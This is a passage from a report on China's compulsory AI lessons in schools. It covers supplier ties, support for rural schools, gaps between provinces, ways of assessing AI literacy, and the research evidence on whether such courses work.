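The most serious objection to the spending is that suppliers get paid whether or not students learn anything. Some Chinese education research supports this objection. Zeng, Huang and Yuan propose that districts use their data to find schools that have the equipment but don't hold the lessons, which implies that such schools exist. According to Liu, Hao and Zhou, many schools present competition prizes, programming certificates and robot shows as proof that their AI education works. A head teacher who needs something to show visitors has a good reason to buy an impressive-looking robot, even if a set of cheap cameras would teach more children.

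Nanjing's robot dogs also show how close officials and suppliers can be. The city's equipment centre developed the school version with Weilan and is leading work on the guide for using such robots in schools. Weilan helped to organise the ceremony, and its chairman, Liu Weichao, has said that the next version for developers will follow the guide. Such close cooperation could make the product safer, since the company will know what schools want, but it could also produce a guide that suits one company's robot. Schools would have more reason to trust the guide if teachers and rival manufacturers had a large part in writing it.

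The sums needn't be large. *这只诞生于南京、多次升级迭代的机器狗，登上世界机器人大会舞台* (Ziniu News, 2026) reports that Weilan aimed to sell the A3 to families from just under 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and had sold more than 25,000 BabyAlpha robots by August, over 90 percent of them to households. At that price, 42 dogs would cost about 420,000 yuan, though the price for schools may be different and it is unclear who paid. The company may benefit more from thousands of children telling their parents about the dog than from any payment.

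Pan has given two answers that bear on this criticism. The first, the policy of basic kits for everyone, is a good answer as far as the kits go. The second is that schools and industry should help each other. In June he said that Nanjing's schools had joined the city's drive to build up its AI industry rather than waiting passively for technology, with companies developing products and schools trying them out. He argued that the real needs of schools would then guide the technology.

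He evidently doesn't see a supplier's gain as a problem in itself. Schools get better products when companies listen to teachers, and a local firm can send someone to fix a broken robot. But trying out an unfinished product takes up lesson time, and a school with eight AI lessons a year has very little to spare. The city could answer the criticism more fully by publishing what it paid, how many lessons used the equipment and what the students could do afterwards.

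### Jiangsu's promise to weak schools

Jiangsu has promised that no school will be left out, and has three measures to help those that can't manage alone. Organisations that supply the course materials send trainers to rural schools, depending on which materials each school has chosen. The province streams complete lessons to remote schools that would struggle to offer the course. Technical specialists help online or in person when something doesn't work.

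Together the measures address the most obvious reasons for a school to drop the course: a teacher who doesn't know how to begin, no suitable teacher at all, or a computer that can't run the software. But a trainer from a supplier will teach teachers to use that supplier's materials, which is useful immediately but may leave them less able to judge whether another course would be better.

The streamed lessons matter most because they can reach the schools with the fewest resources. A child in a village can watch a program misidentify a piece of blue-printed cloth as a kite just as well as a child in Nantong can, but she can test her own scarf only if her school has a camera and someone who can set it up.

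Xu and Zhang also suggest that neighbouring schools share a full-time AI teacher who visits each of them every week. Ten village schools with six classes each need about 14 AI lessons a week between them, which is close to a full timetable for one person. The teacher would spend a lot of time travelling, but would give the same lesson often enough to get good at it.

Some lessons need no computers at all. In one of the activities that Xu and Zhang recommend, one group of students plays the training data and another plays the learning program. For a class in Dingxi, a potato-growing area of Gansu, they suggest a lesson on image recognition with photographs of healthy and diseased potato leaves. A teacher could combine the two ideas:

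1. One group holds up a picture of a leaf, and the other guesses "healthy" or "diseased".
2. The first group says whether the guess was right.
3. After several leaves, the guessers write down the rule they are using, perhaps "brown spots mean disease".
4. The first group shows them a healthy leaf with mud on it.

When the rule fails, the class learns why a program needs varied examples. The teacher would still need to explain that a real classifier has no such written rule. Rural children may well understand this lesson better than city children, because they know what a sick potato plant looks like. Such activities can't replace practice with real AI, especially for learning to check a chatbot's answers.

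Xu and Zhang warn against relabelling old programming, robotics or craft activities as "AI" without changing them. A school without a trained teacher would be tempted to meet the requirement this way, and the relabelled lessons would look the same as the real course on the timetable.

### From a handful of tablets to humanoid robots

Equipment varies widely even between city schools. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that classrooms at No. 9 Primary School in Hunnan, a district of the provincial capital Shenyang, share only a handful of tablets. Cao Wanying's lesson on Zhuge Liang and Lu Yuxiao's on Kitty both took place there, so good teaching can make up for some missing equipment, though it can't give every child much practice on so few tablets.

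At the other extreme is Beijing New Talent Academy, the private school that charges $39,000 a year. Its students program humanoid robots to play football, attend coding workshops and train on flight simulators. One 13-year-old, Peng Gaodi, told Reuters he had used AI to build more than 200 apps. If all 2,000 or so students pay the full fee, the school takes in about $78 million a year, two and a half times the public spending Reuters found in procurement documents. The fee covers everything the school does, and Reuters found only part of the public spending, but families at the academy clearly have far more money than those in Hunnan.

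Liu Wei, the headmaster, told Reuters that only a small minority of his students would become AI scientists or engineers. He wants the rest to use AI as an everyday tool for learning and making things. A state school could have the same aim with far less money. The academy's extra money can buy time and attention, so a student whose app doesn't work can find an adult to help and try again the next day.

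Public money also goes to model schools. On 3 October Beijing named a second group of 50 model institutions for AI in education, 45 of them primary and secondary schools, according to *Beijing Names 50 Model Schools to Spearhead Capital-Wide AI Education Push* (2026). One is Tsinghua University High School, which has an AI teaching platform and a sports hall where AI assesses students' rope skipping and sit-ups. The city hopes other schools will copy what works. But the 45 new model schools equal about 3 percent of the more than 1,400 schools that take part in Beijing's AI lessons. Many were probably strong before the city chose them, so their methods may not work as well elsewhere.

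Rural schools sometimes use a great deal of AI without teaching much about it. At Funan County Qinqing High School in Anhui, 4,000 students, mostly the children of migrant workers, learn their main subjects from AI-generated lessons on tablets because the school can't find enough qualified teachers. The headmaster, Yang Tianliang, told Reuters that university admissions had risen from below 60 percent to 90 percent in recent years, and he partly credited the system. Reuters couldn't verify the figures. His students may spend more hours with AI than anyone at the private academy, but they need a separate lesson on how it works and when it is wrong. They arguably need that lesson more than most students, because the AI could teach them incorrect mathematics.

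Elsewhere in rural Anhui, student volunteers from Chuzhou University took robots to Baiqiao village in July and set them up in the village committee's meeting room. Guangming Daily reported in *滁州学院：把人工智能带进乡村课堂* (2026) that the children were delighted when a robot dog knocked down another robot. A visit like this can make children curious about AI, but the volunteers and their robots stay only for a short time.

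### Gaps between provinces

Yunnan, a poorer province in the mountainous south-west, plans more AI lessons than wealthy Jiangsu requires. Its plan, published in August 2026, sets one lesson a week in grades 4 and 7 and at least eight a year in the other grades, Li Peiliang (李配亮, 2026) reported in *云南将定向培养人工智能通识教育师资*. This comes to about 126 class hours over grades 1 to 9, compared with Jiangsu's minimum of 84.

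Yunnan has until 2030 to reach all its students, and it still has to find many of the teachers. It wants its cities and prefectures to reserve some of their state-funded teacher-training places for future information technology or science teachers. It also plans to retrain existing teachers and bring in part-time ones from universities and technology companies. Technology companies are much easier to find in Kunming, the provincial capital, than in a mountain county. The province aims to develop about 100 leading AI teachers, who could train others but could teach only a small fraction of the classes themselves.

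Required hours are therefore a poor measure of the gap between provinces. A child in Yunnan might have a weekly lesson with a teacher who is still learning the subject, while a child in Nanjing has a monthly lesson with a trained teacher and a kit, and it isn't obvious which child would learn more.

No published survey seems to compare the AI lessons of rural and urban children, or of children in different provinces. Officials count the schools that offer the course, the kits delivered and the views of training videos. It would be more useful to record, for a random sample of schools, how many of the required lessons took place, who taught them and how many children shared each device. Jiangsu could begin with the schools that receive its streamed lessons, since its officials already know which ones they are.

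## How is learning measured, and do the lessons work?

In November 2026 the Ministry of Education told local authorities to measure students' AI literacy, but it gave them no test for this. Studies of short AI courses mostly find that students know more about AI afterwards. There is much less evidence that they catch more false statements or use chatbots more sensibly at home.

### What the ministry wants measured

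In its covering notice to the 2026 framework, reprinted by the Fujian news site 东南网, the ministry tells local authorities to add AI literacy to two existing systems, the quality assessment of schools and districts and the "comprehensive quality evaluation" of students. The student evaluation is a record of each student's conduct, studies, health, arts and practical work. Some senior high schools and universities consult it when they choose students, so a poor entry, unlike a poor review of the school, could count against a student who applies to them.

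The ministry also wants regular monitoring at each stage of schooling. This doesn't have to mean testing every child. If a province tested 1,000 grade 8 students chosen at random and half of them passed, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The true share would then very likely be between 47 and 53 percent. In practice, a province would test whole classes, and it would need more students for the same precision because classmates resemble each other. The sampled students don't need individual marks, so schools would have little reason to drill them. An entry in a student's own record has to be fair to that student, which is much harder to achieve.

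The ministry favours performance assessment, which means judging students by how they carry out a realistic task instead of by a written test. According to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), an official said that local authorities and schools should use performance assessment. The notice only encourages them to, so a county short of time could probably comply with a multiple-choice test.

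Such a written test would miss much of the framework because, as Tang and Liu point out, values and ways of thinking are hard to measure directly with pen and paper. A ten-year-old may know the right answer to "Should you let a chatbot make important decisions for you?" and still do whatever the chatbot suggests.

Two weeks before the ministry published the framework, Reuters reported that China had no standard way to measure AI literacy and that schools were left to experiment. Selena Guo of the research firm China Policy said that mature, widely used scoring guides for the compulsory grades were still being developed. The ministry has now set 12 indicators to assess, but teachers can't give marks using only a list of indicators. Shanghai is further along because its July 2026 assessment framework describes three levels of performance.

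### How Cai Ke would do it

Cai Ke, the education professor at Minzu University, suggested to Zhang that each region build a bank of realistic tasks with scoring rules. Schools would require students to hand in outlines, drafts and notes on their revisions. Teachers would regularly question students orally in class and keep each version of their work.

In an invented example, a grade 8 class takes a task from the district's bank that asks students to use a chatbot to help write a one-page leaflet telling elderly neighbours what to do in a heatwave. One student writes an outline before she opens the chatbot. She saves the chatbot's draft and her final version. In her notes she explains that she replaced a phone number because the city's website gave a different one, and removed a tip about ice baths because she couldn't find a medical source for it.

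Her teacher asks why she checked those two points and not the advice to drink water. She answers that she already knew about the water from her health textbook, while a wrong number could leave someone without help. For judging content, one of the 12 indicators, the scoring rules might look like this:

| Level | What the student does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Says she checked the text but can't name a claim she checked |
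| 2 | Names a claim, shows the source she compared it with and corrects the text |
| 3 | Also explains why she checked those claims and what is still uncertain |

She would reach level 3. A student who handed in an equally good leaflet but couldn't answer the question might get level 1.

Teachers need shared scoring rules because some are stricter than others. A district could have two teachers score the same 30 leaflets without seeing each other's marks. If they agreed on only 15, the district would need clearer rules before it compared schools.

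Students could fake any of this evidence. A chatbot can write an outline and invent a history of revisions. Oral questioning is harder to cheat on, but it favours students who speak easily. Time is a larger problem, because a class might spend two lessons on the leaflet and most of a third on questions, and many schools have only eight AI lessons a year. They may manage only one such task a year.

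Software could do some of the marking. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) describes a trial with 111 students in six secondary classrooms in East Asia, where an AI program used preset criteria to grade the instructions that students wrote for a chatbot. The researchers also examined how accurate its grades were. A district should check a program's accuracy before using it to mark students' work.

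A short written test can also measure one skill fairly well. Give every student the same AI answer of 20 sentences, 5 of them false, and ask them to mark the false ones. Counting only the errors they find would reward a student who marks everything. It is better to subtract the share of true sentences that the student wrongly marked:

score = (false sentences marked ÷ 5) − (true sentences marked ÷ 15)

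A student who marks four false sentences and three true ones scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. One who marks all 20 scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a student who marks none. Students therefore get no credit for distrusting everything or trusting everything, which fits the ministry's wish that they avoid both.

Cai also thinks the indicators test the adults: whether schools can set rules that people can follow, whether teachers show careful checking in class, and whether parents help children keep thinking for themselves. Inspectors could assess the first two during a quality review, for example by watching a teacher use a chatbot in front of a class to see whether she checks the answer.

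### Entrance exams

Reuters reports that the north-western regions of Ningxia and Gansu are among those planning to add AI literacy to high-stakes school entrance exams by 2027. If this includes the summer 2027 exams, the first students tested on it are already in their final year, and many may have had only a few AI lessons.

The ministry official told Xinhua that the framework should not become a new set of exam-oriented criteria, because that could add to students' workload. However, the covering notice does not ban its use in entrance exams, and it is unclear whether Ningxia and Gansu will change their plans.

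The ministry wants AI literacy to count when officials judge schools and when schools evaluate students, but it doesn't want anyone to treat AI literacy as an exam subject. These aims are difficult to combine. Chinese families take a close interest in anything that could affect admission to a good school, and an examiner who has to mark tens of thousands of papers will prefer questions with one right answer, since parents can't easily dispute the result. Once students have to define "hallucination" in an exam, a teacher with only a few periods left to prepare them will sensibly have them learn the definition instead of looking for examples.

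There is still a reasonable case for exams, which would protect the AI hours and give poorer regions a strong reason to find teachers. Schools tend to take periods from subjects that don't count and give them to subjects that do, which is presumably why Yantai had to forbid schools to use the AI hours for anything else. But exams would also penalise students whose schools had found neither a teacher nor working tablets, and there are probably more such schools in Gansu than in Shanghai.

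The effects of an AI exam would depend largely on its format. Dongguan, a city in Guangdong, already tests information technology at a computer in grade 8. From 2028, half of its physical education mark for senior high entrance will come from results collected during the school years. An AI mark could work in a similar way and include two or three projects like the leaflet. Teachers would still prepare students for the assessment, but they would do so by having them check and revise AI output. For now, testing random samples of students seems wiser than an exam, because a bad test would do less damage if only some students took it.

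### The average effect is large on paper

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It combines 57 results from 16 articles about AI lessons in schools. The average effect, written *g*, is 0.892. In a comparison of two groups, *g* is roughly:

*g* ≈ (average score with lessons − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

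The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. On a test where students without lessons average 60 and the standard deviation is 10, students with lessons would average about 69. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with lessons would do better than about 81 percent of those without. The confidence interval runs from 0.548 to 1.236 standard deviations, which corresponds to 71 to 89 percent.

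An earlier summary, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, covers 64 studies from 2019 to 2023 and has almost the same average, 0.897. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the studies behind both summaries may share the same faults. *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* (Erbaş and Topçubaşı, 2026), a review of the field, lists these faults: many courses were short, samples were small, students often rated themselves, and some studies had no comparison group.

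Another problem is publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe bias. Those meta-analyses cover AI as a learning tool, not lessons about AI, but small education studies of both kinds face similar pressures.

Suppose a course has a true effect of 0.2 and many researchers each test it with 25 students who take the course and 25 who don't. Chance can easily shift the result of such a small study, so a positive effect must reach about 0.55 to count as statistically significant. If journals published only the significant positive results, every published effect would be at least about 0.55, almost three times the true effect.

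The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference between school levels, years or types of publication, and it concludes that the lessons work consistently in different contexts. Its 16 articles are too few to support that conclusion, because comparing a handful of primary school studies with a handful of junior high school studies could easily miss a real difference. The articles also contribute three or four results each on average, and several results from the same class provide less evidence than the same number from different classes.

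Lessons about AI very probably teach children something about AI, even if the average is too high. If the true figure were half as large, about 0.45, the average student with lessons would still be ahead of two thirds of those without.

### Knowledge

Four recent studies show more clearly what students learned and how researchers measured it. Kong, Yang and Chow's *Teaching Machine Learning to Senior Primary Students* (2025) evaluated a primary school course in Hong Kong. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) compared two courses for low-achieving secondary students in the same city. Erbaş and Topçubaşı worked with third-graders in Türkiye, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* evaluated the two-hour workshop for middle school students.

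| Course | Students | Length | Compared with | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, grade 6 | 145 at one school | 6 hours | The same students beforehand | Understanding of machine learning | Significant gain |
| Hong Kong, secondary | Low achievers at low-resource schools | 8 weeks or a 4-hour workshop | Each other | AI literacy, including prompting and judging content | Significant gains, no difference between the two |
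| Türkiye, grade 3 | 93 in four classes | 8 weeks, 14 to 18 hours | Two classes with ordinary lessons | Performance on AI literacy tasks | Partial η² = 0.629 |
| Middle school workshop | Classes at one school | 2 hours | Other students at the school | Handling of a chatbot in a science task | Better handling |

Both Chinese courses took place in Hong Kong, which runs its own school system, so the results may not apply to a village school in Jiangsu.

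The grade 6 course is the most useful comparison for the new lessons on the mainland because its six hours equal eight or nine class hours, about what Beijing requires in a year. The students learned about neural networks and k-nearest neighbours, a simpler method that classifies a new item by finding the most similar stored examples. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and used small robots to test the ideas.

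Kong and colleagues found that the students understood machine learning and deep learning significantly better afterwards. A significant gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. With 145 students, an average gain of about a sixth of the standard deviation of their score changes would be significant. Students may also do a little better on a second test because they remember the first, although that seems unlikely to explain much when the questions are about neural networks.

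The study in Türkiye had a comparison group and found a very large effect. After researchers adjusted for starting scores, group membership accounted for about 63 percent of the remaining differences in final scores (partial η²). For computational thinking, which they tested separately, the figure was about 20 percent.

Erbaş and Topçubaşı had the children build two kinds of LEGO system. One followed a rule written in advance, such as switching on a light when a sensor detects movement. The other used a classifier that the children trained with examples of body poses. In a recycling task, each pose stood for paper, plastic or glass, and the children had to work out that the program recognised only the poses, not the materials. At the end, they had to decide whether their own invention needed AI and justify their answer.

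The other classes had their usual Life Studies lessons, so part of the effect comes from testing ideas that only one group had been taught. The result is good evidence that eight-year-olds can learn the difference between a trained program and a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that LEGO teaches it better than cards or a tablet would. Each side had only two classes, so one very good teacher could have made a large difference. The children also had 14 to 18 hours of lessons in eight weeks, at least twice what most Chinese schools must offer in a year.

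Erbaş and Topçubaşı cite a meta-analysis, relevant to Nanjing's robot dogs, in which educational robots had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on computational thinking. They conclude that access to robots is not enough. Young children also tend to call anything that moves by itself AI, so a robot without a good explanation could strengthen this misunderstanding.

### Confidence

Many evaluators of AI courses ask participants how much they think they know. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a study of an online course for 87 university teachers, notes that most AI literacy training for educators ends with this kind of self-assessment. Self-assessments are cheap to run, and scores usually rise by the end of a course.

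Self-ratings of AI literacy are a poor substitute for a test. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a mismatch between people's self-ratings and objective measures. One reason is that people need some knowledge of AI to notice what they don't know. A 12-year-old who uses Doubao every evening may feel like an expert because she has never noticed it make a mistake.

A good lesson can even lower the rating. Suppose a student strongly agrees (5 out of 5) that she can tell when AI is wrong, but finds only one of the five errors in the 20-sentence test. After a term of lessons she finds three, but lowers her rating to 3 because she has learned how convincing a false answer can be. Her classmate spends the term driving a robot dog, enjoys it and raises his rating from 3 to 5, but still finds only one error. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the lessons would seem to have worked for him and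 failed for her.

Children also tend to give the answer they think the teacher wants. This is a particular problem for the values part of the framework, where the expected answers are obvious.

Confidence is still worth measuring, since a student who feels helpless in front of a machine probably won't question it. In *Developing and validating an artificial intelligent empowerment instrument*, Kong and Yang measure "AI empowerment" in its own right, and they used their instrument to evaluate a programme for secondary and university students. But a school that wants to know whether its students can check an answer should test that skill directly.

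### Spotting false output

There is less evidence on this skill. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, the low-achieving students in Hong Kong improved particularly in writing prompts and evaluating content. That is encouraging, because one might expect such lessons to help mainly children who already do well.

The same study found that a four-hour workshop worked as well as a course spread over eight weeks. Schools in Shandong can choose between one "AI week" and monthly lessons, and the Hong Kong result suggests that grouping the lessons together does no great harm, at least in the short run. But finding no difference between two courses doesn't prove that they are equally effective, especially if the groups were small, and it doesn't show which students would remember more a year later.

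Judging whether a statement is true is a different skill from recognising that AI made it, because a chatbot can write an accurate paragraph about photosynthesis and a neighbour can start a false rumour about school admissions. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* found that children could not tell whether a person or an AI had made what they were shown, and warns that they may trust AI content too much if they think it comes from a person. As AI output gets harder to recognise, checking claims will probably remain useful for longer than guessing who wrote them.

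Even a good test of error-spotting has a weakness, because students know that the text contains errors and look for them. At home, nobody gives them that warning. Teachers could test the skill better by hiding an error in an assignment that seems to be about something else and recording which students notice. They would have to explain the trick afterwards, and it would work only a few times with the same class.

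### What students do afterwards

The study of the two-hour workshop came closer to testing this. Two days after the workshop, students worked on science problems with a chatbot, and the researchers observed, among other things, whether they accepted a prompt that left out information the task required. Students who had attended the workshop managed the chatbot better than those who hadn't.

Two hours is about three class hours, so any Chinese school could fit such a workshop into its year. However, the researchers had to form the groups by class schedule instead of at random, so the students who attended may have been better at science to begin with. They also didn't test how well the students did without a chatbot. Two days is also a very short time, and children who still remember a lesson then may have returned to their old habits by the following month.

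Researchers followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 who started using generative AI at different times, and compared those who had started with those who hadn't yet. Fortune (2026) reported that AI raised homework scores by 18 percent and cut homework time by 30 percent. Within six months, however, monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. College entrance exam results fell by 18 to 24 percent, and the drop was largest after two years.

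If these are percentages of the marks, the effects are very large. A student who would have scored 500 of the 750 points in the university entrance exam would score 380 to 410 instead. Economists often report such effects as a percentage of a standard deviation, which would make them far smaller, though still worrying. Some students may also have turned to AI because they were already struggling, in which case AI would be blamed for a decline that had begun without it. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than teachers' stories about polished holiday essays and poor exam scripts.

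The study concerns the use of AI and doesn't evaluate the lessons, but it suggests a demanding way to judge them. If the lessons change how students use chatbots, the closed-book exam scores of students who have had them should fall less after they start using AI than the scores of other students. A child who can define a language model but still copies its answers would show no benefit on this measure.

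### Results from the new courses

It is too early to judge the courses that began in autumn 2026. The first term runs into January, and a school with one lesson a month had given only three or four by the end of November. Beijing completed its first year of compulsory lessons in summer 2026, so it could have tested students at the start and end of that year, but it is unclear whether it did.

The China Youth and Children Research Center's survey of students' AI use gives researchers a baseline for measuring changes in behaviour. The survey, whose results China Daily (2026) reported in April, dates from the summer of 2025, before compulsory lessons began in Beijing, one of the places surveyed. Repeating it in 2027 with the same questions would show whether fewer students let AI write their homework. Any change might not be due to the lessons, because chatbots have improved enormously since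 2025 and more children now use them.

The uneven rollout could help separate the effect of the lessons from these other changes. In Yunnan, for example, some schools will have to wait for trained teachers. If the province drew lots to decide which schools got them first, it could give students in both groups the same test a year later and compare the scores to estimate the effect of a year of lessons. The schools would be no worse off than under any other order.
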